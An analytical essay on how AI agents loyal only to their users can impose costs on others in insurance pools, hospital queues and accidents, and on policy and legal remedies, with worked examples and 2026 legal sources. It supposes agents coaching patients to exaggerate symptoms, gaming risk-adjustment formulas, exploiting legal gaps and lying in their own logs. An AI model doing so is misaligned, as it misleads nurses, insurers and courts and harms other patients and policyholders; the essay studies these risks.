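The device that moves a hazard next door cost 119, slightly less than removing the hazard or insuring against it, so a fully loyal agent bought it and the neighbour's expected loss rose by 100. If the government charged buyers another 100, the device would cost 219 and the same agent would choose removal or insurance. The agent would not need to know that the neighbour exists, and its principal would pay only 1 more. But somebody would have to work out how much harm the device does and collect the charge.

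### Making everyone buy insurance

The simplest rule for an insurance pool is a mandate, which makes cover compulsory. If Dora, Emil and Fay must all buy cover at 2,000, the total surplus rises from 400 to 1,200, its level before loyal agents broke up the pool. But Dora is 600 worse off than she would be without cover.

A government only needs to know who has insurance to run a mandate. With only that information, it can't tell Dora, whose cover is worth more than her own claims, from someone like Jack, whose plan was worth less to him than it cost to provide.

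Governments usually enforce mandates with a fine, and a loyal agent will compare the fine with the cost of obeying. Suppose the fine is 300. Dora loses 600 by staying and 300 by leaving, so her agent tells her to leave. The price rises to 2,500, and Emil now loses 100 by staying, which is still better than paying the fine. The total surplus is 800. Only a fine of at least 600 would keep Dora in the pool. (The Affordable Care Act had a fine for going without cover, but Congress cut it to zero from 2019.)

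An agent will also look for the cheapest plan that satisfies the law. If the required minimum is low, healthy people will choose the plans with the least coverage and leave sicker people to pay for the generous ones.

### Paying people to stay

A subsidy can keep Dora in the pool without making her worse off. If the government pays 600 towards everyone's premium, Dora pays 1,400, which is what the cover is worth to her. The subsidies cost 1,800 in taxes. If raising each unit of tax costs the economy an extra 0.30, as Saltzman and colleagues assumed, the taxes cause a loss of 540, which is less than the 800 gained by restoring the pool.

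Paying only Dora would be much cheaper, but the government would have to know that she is the healthy one, and Emil's agent would have an incentive to make him look healthy. Governments can instead use something easier to check, such as age. In 2022 Maryland began giving extra subsidies to young adults, who tend to be healthier.

The American exchanges link the subsidy to the price of insurance. Drake, Meiselbach and Polsky (2025), in *Efficient Subsidy Targeting in the Health Insurance Marketplaces*, explain that each customer who qualifies pays a set share of income for a benchmark plan, and the government pays the rest. Suppose a customer's share is $1,500 a year and the benchmark plan costs $6,000, so the subsidy is $4,500. If healthy people leave and the price rises to $7,000, the subsidy rises to $5,500 and she still pays $1,500. Their departure therefore gives her agent no reason to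 tell her to leave too, and taxpayers pay the extra $1,000.

Using Maryland's records for 2022 to 2024, Drake and colleagues estimated how much subsidies affect enrolment. An extra $10 a month raised the chance of having cover by about 6.5 percentage points for people with incomes below twice the poverty line, and by about 2.5 points for people above it. They calculated that every $10 million a year of state subsidy could keep about 5,000 people insured, at $2,000 each, but that the cost per person would rise considerably once the state had fully subsidised the poorer group. Agents that noticed every price change might make people respond more strongly both to subsidies and to cuts in them.

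### Limiting when people may join or leave

If people could buy health insurance at any time, a loyal agent would wait to buy it until its principal fell ill. Suppose everyone expects to claim 1,000 a year for ten years and 3,000 a year for the next ten, and cover is worth 400 a year more to each person than their expected claims. Agents advise everyone to join after ten years. The price is then 3,000 a year, and each person gains 400 a year for ten years, or 4,000 in total.

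Now suppose that people must join at the start and stay. With equal numbers of younger and older members, the price is 2,000. Each person pays 40,000 over the 20 years for cover worth 48,000, a gain of 8,000. Everyone is better off by their own standards, though each would still like to be the only one allowed to join late. The rule works less well if some people already know they will stay healthy, because they lose by joining, as Dora did.

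A government can also let people join late and charge them more. Americans who delay joining the part of Medicare that covers doctors' bills usually pay a premium 10% higher for each full year they waited.

The exchanges let people choose a plan once a year, with exceptions for events such as marriage or losing an employer's cover. This stops people from buying insurance at the moment they need treatment. Dora's agent could still cancel her policy at the next annual deadline, and a capable agent would also find every exception.

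Longer commitments would keep insurance pools more stable, but they would trap people in plans that had become expensive or dropped their doctors. They would also weaken the competition that lowered premiums in the Californian simulations. One compromise is to let people change insurer every year but make them wait before moving to a more generous level of cover. Agents could still shop for a lower price, but they could not move their principals to more generous cover just before an operation.

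### Making plans compete on cover, not customers

Mandates and subsidies keep people insured, but they do not stop healthy and sick people from choosing different plans. Risk adjustment is meant to keep this from driving up the price of generous cover. Suppose a basic plan and a generous plan have 100 members each. In the basic plan, a healthy person claims 1,000 a year and a sick person claims 3,000. The generous plan pays 500 more of either person's bills.

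| | Basic plan | Generous plan |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy members | 80 | 20 |
| Sick members | 20 | 80 |
| Average claims | 1,400 | 3,100 |
| Transfer per member | Pays 600 | Receives 600 |
| Average cost after the transfer | 2,000 | 2,500 |

Without the transfer, the generous plan costs 1,700 more than the basic one: 500 for the extra cover and 1,200 because its members are sicker. A healthy person who values the extra cover at 600 would therefore choose the basic plan. With the transfer, the generous plan costs only 500 more, so a loyal agent tells her to take it, and the agent's advice no longer pushes up the price for sicker members.

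Handel and colleagues prove that in markets with adverse selection, stronger risk adjustment increases the benefit of helping people choose, and can turn a loss from better choices into a gain.

Transfers can also make prevention profitable. The insurer with the diabetes programme lost 800 on each newcomer, who paid 2,000 and cost 2,800. If it received 1,000 for each diabetic member, it would gain 200 on each newcomer instead. The payment has to depend on the diagnosis rather than the bills, because an insurer that got back whatever it spent would have no reason to prevent illness.

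Regulators therefore need a formula that predicts each person's costs, and agents on both sides can exploit its errors. Suppose the formula predicts 3,000 for every diabetic, but mild cases cost 2,400 and severe ones 3,600. An insurer's agent could choose clinics and covered drugs that attract people with mild diabetes and deter those with severe diabetes, earning 600 on each mild case without making anyone healthier. An insurer can also increase its payments by recording more diagnoses. Medicare pays private plans more for members whose records show more illness, and economists have found that these plans record more illness than traditional Medicare would for the same people.

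A patient's agent can use information that the formula doesn't have yet. If a scan shows that a seemingly healthy woman will need an operation costing 20,000, her agent will put her in the generous plan for a year. The formula still counts her as healthy, so her insurer gets no compensation for the operation. If many agents do this, the price gap widens again. Regulators could add scans and fitness data to the formula, but they would then need much more private information about everyone.

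Risk adjustment can also drive healthy people out of insurance. In the example, it raised the cost of the basic plan from 1,400 to 2,000. A healthy person willing to pay up to 1,500 for basic cover would buy it before the transfer but not afterwards, unless there was a mandate or a subsidy.

### Rules for queues

A hospital can let patients' agents decide who comes in, but have a nurse who serves all the patients assess each arrival and decide who is seen first. A needless visit then does little harm to the people who are most ill. Suppose that 8 patients arrive each hour, 2 of them urgent, at the department with one doctor. Urgent patients wait 6 minutes and the others wait 30. If a ninth patient arrives with a minor complaint and the nurse rates her correctly, the urgent patients wait only 45 seconds longer, but the other six wait 37.5 minutes longer.

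The nurse needs accurate information about each patient. She can measure blood pressure and oxygen, but she mostly has to rely on what the patient says about pain or dizziness, and an agent could coach the patient to exaggerate these symptoms. The assessment also takes time and can be wrong. A health service can offer a similar assessment by phone before people leave home, and unlike a patient's own agent, it can find out how busy each hospital is.

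Charging for visits would make a loyal agent count the delay to others. If an hour is worth 10 to a typical patient, a visit that adds four hours to other people's stays costs them 40. Suppose the hospital charges that amount, and that staying at home with a real emergency is as bad for each patient as losing 100 hours. The effect of the charge depends on how much the patient can afford:

| Patient | Worth of an hour to her | Time worth as much as the charge | Goes if the chance of an emergency is above |
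|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.50 | 16 hours | 17% |
| Typical | 10 | 4 hours | 5% |
| Rich | 100 | 24 minutes | 1.4% |

For the typical patient, the charge gives the same threshold as an agent with w = 1. But it keeps a poor patient at home despite a 15% chance of an emergency, while a rich one still comes in with a 2% chance. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned American families to different charges in the 1970s, and those facing higher charges cut back on useful care as well as less useful care.

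A hospital could refund the charge in real emergencies, but most patients with a 15% chance of an emergency would still pay. It could scale the charge to income, but that would require financial records. The right charge also changes by the hour, because a visit on a quiet night delays hardly anyone.

Booking rules can move visits to those quiet times. A patient with a sore ankle could book a slot early the next morning and wait at home. However, fast agents may take the best slots before people without agents can, and some people are too ill to wait or to manage a booking system. A hospital would have to limit each person to one booking and keep some slots for patients who arrive without one.

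A deposit would discourage agents from reserving places they may not use. If each of the three restaurants kept a deposit of 20 when a diner cancelled, Kate's agent would have to weigh losing 40 against the inconvenience of asking her friends where they wanted to eat.

### When the person who causes harm cannot pay for it

The law can make people pay for direct harm after it happens. A loyal agent then has a reason to protect strangers, because injuring them would cost its principal money, but this works only if the principal can pay.

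Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models someone who chooses how much effort, x, to spend on avoiding an accident. The chance of an accident is p(x) and the harm is L. The best level of care for everyone together minimises

x + p(x)L

A person whose assets y are less than the harm L from an accident cannot lose more than y. If they are risk-neutral and always liable for accidents they cause, they minimise x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)L, where x is their spending on care and p(x) is the probability of an accident. They therefore take too little care.

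Suppose a user has assets of 30,000 and her agent could cause an accident that does 100,000 of harm. A precaution that takes effort she values at 2,000 would lower the chance of the accident from 10% to 5%. It would prevent 5,000 of expected harm but save her only 5% × 30,000 = 1,500, because she can't pay more than she has. An agent that serves only her will therefore advise against it.

Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they were careless. If the user takes the precaution, she spends effort worth 2,000 and owes nothing. If she doesn't, she faces a 10% chance of losing 30,000, or 3,000 on average, so her agent recommends the precaution. Under this rule she takes care if her assets are above 20,000. Strict liability makes her pay even if she was careful, and under it she takes care only if her assets are above 40,000. But a negligence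 rule requires courts to know which precautions were reasonable. It also gives careful people no reason to do dangerous things less often.

People with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. If this user bought full cover, 70% of her premium would pay for losses she could never have paid herself. A government can make the insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see whether she takes the precaution, it charges her 5,000 if she does and 10,000 if she doesn't, so she takes it. If the insurer can't see this, she pays 10,000 either way and takes no care, which could be worse than having no insurance. An insurer could probably check whether an agent's spending limit was switched on more easily than how carefully the user read the agent's warnings.

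A government could also allow only people with enough assets to use dangerous agents. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that such a rule can exclude people who ought to take part. Someone with 30,000 might be willing to pay the expected harm of 5,000 but could not pay 100,000.

Another option is to hold a richer party liable, such as the company that provides the agent. This reduces danger if the company can control what the agent does. Governments can also require specific precautions, but regulators must then know which are worthwhile, and users who comply still don't pay for the remaining harm.

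### Who caused the harm?

Even a rich principal may never have to pay, because the victim usually has to prove what caused the loss. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the general rule that a person is liable only if the loss would not have happened without something that person did or failed to do. It may be impossible to recover the reasoning that led an AI from an input to an action, and then nobody can show what the system would have done if its user had been more careful.

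Small risks to many people cause a different problem. When one household's window bars diverted burglars to 100 other houses, each neighbour's chance of a burglary rose from 10% to 10.08%. If one of those houses is burgled, the chance that the bars caused the burglary is 0.08 / 10.08, or about 0.8%. No neighbour could prove that the bars probably caused it, so the household would pay for none of the harm, even if the law treated diversion as a wrong.

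English law sometimes relaxes the rule when several careless parties contribute to a single harm. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce saw no reason in principle why courts could not apply this approach to AI. The approach would rarely help a patient treated too late because of several false alarms, since the people ahead of her were probably not careless in seeking help.

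### What the law does now

Under English law, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Developers and businesses that deploy AI can also be liable for what it does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable when someone else uses the model in an unforeseeable way. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that contracts will settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain. A stranger harmed by an agent has no contract with any of these companies and will usually have to prove negligence.

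Replacing a human employee with an AI agent can leave that stranger with a weaker claim. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's carelessness at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Because an AI system is not a legal person, nobody is liable for its mistakes in this way, and the victim must normally show that some person or company was at fault. Hospitals are an exception because they owe their patients a duty they cannot delegate. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool despite taking every reasonable step.

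Britain also has strict liability for defective products, but it mostly excludes software that is not part of a physical product. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, proposes to include software and AI. It would also let courts presume a defect when one is exceptionally difficult to prove, unless the producer showed otherwise.

The EU has already made similar changes. Its new directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective AI and other software, even if they were not at fault. The directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EUbusiness explains that when a defect or its link to the damage is excessively difficult to prove, a court may let the victim show only that it was likely.

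The EU's product liability directive covers only defective products, and it is unclear whether an agent is defective if it harms a stranger by doing exactly what its user wanted. The EU abandoned a separate directive on AI liability, so national law determines when the user has to pay.

State law governs most accident liability in the United States. California's *AB 316*, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that the victim was partly to blame, according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

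These laws would not help Emil when Dora's departure raises his premium. She was free to cancel her policy, and English courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness unless the careless person had taken on some responsibility for the victim.

### Who should control an agent's access?

A website or bank can also protect outsiders by refusing to let agents use its customers' accounts. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a user, a company that provides an agent, and a platform where the user has an account. If the platform can block the agent at will, it can demand a large share of the gains after the user and the company have spent time and money making the agent work there. The user and the company expect this, so they invest less.

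If the user has a right to let the agent in, the user and the provider have more bargaining power and invest more. But the provider has too little reason to make the agent safe, because under the model's bargaining rule it receives only a third of the benefit from reducing harm. A safety feature that costs 40 and prevents 90 of harm is worth only 30 to the provider, so the provider won't build it just to reduce harm.

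The incentive may be even weaker when the harm falls on someone who takes no part in the bargaining, because the provider bears none of the loss unless a law or contract makes it pay. Zhang and Xu subtract all the harm from the gains that the three parties divide, so in their analysis the provider bears part of every loss.

One proposed solution is certification, which gives protected access to agents that meet a published safety standard and lets the platform refuse any that don't. The standard could require agents to limit their requests, which would reduce the load on shared services, and to keep records, which would help courts trace the cause of an accident. In a simulation with invented values, the outcome fell short of the best possible by 19.5% when the platform had control, 17.5% when the user did and 9.5% with certification.

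Most of that improvement came from agents working better rather than from less harm to others. The model has only one kind of investment, which makes an agent both more useful and safer, so it cannot represent a provider that improves its agent's service to the user but neglects everyone else. A platform that certifies agents may want to keep out rivals, and Zhang and Xu think governments may update standards too slowly, so they suggest certification by independent auditors under public supervision.

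### Inside the agent or outside it?

A user can avoid a rule built into her agent by switching to another, but a rule set outside the agent is harder to avoid this way. A hospital's booking system, for example, applies its rules to every patient, whichever agent they use. Outside rules also don't put a developer at a disadvantage for making a considerate product.

But a fully loyal agent will look for the cheapest legal way round an outside rule, such as paying Dora's fine of 300. A more capable agent will find more gaps, and lawmakers can be slow to close them. For example, the Law Commission set the terms of its product liability review in December 2025 and expects to publish its final report in late 2027. An agent that cares about outsiders might choose not to exploit such a gap even while doing so is still legal.

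Outside rules can reduce the amount of information any one party needs. With a charge for delay, the hospital needs the length of its queue, and the patient's agent needs her symptoms. An agent with w = 1 needs both. Liability requires no estimate of the harm in advance, but a court must be able to establish afterwards what happened and why. Risk adjustment needs the most information, because it depends on health records for everyone in the market.

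Many of these outside rules depend on what agents report. A nurse may hear a description of symptoms that an agent wrote, an insurer may receive health records that an agent selected, and a court may rely on an agent's own log of its actions. Triage, risk adjustment and liability work less well if agents lie to protect their principals, and the people running these systems may not find out. A ban on deception should therefore be built into the agent, even where a charge or a mandate can replace the agent's own weighing of other people's losses.
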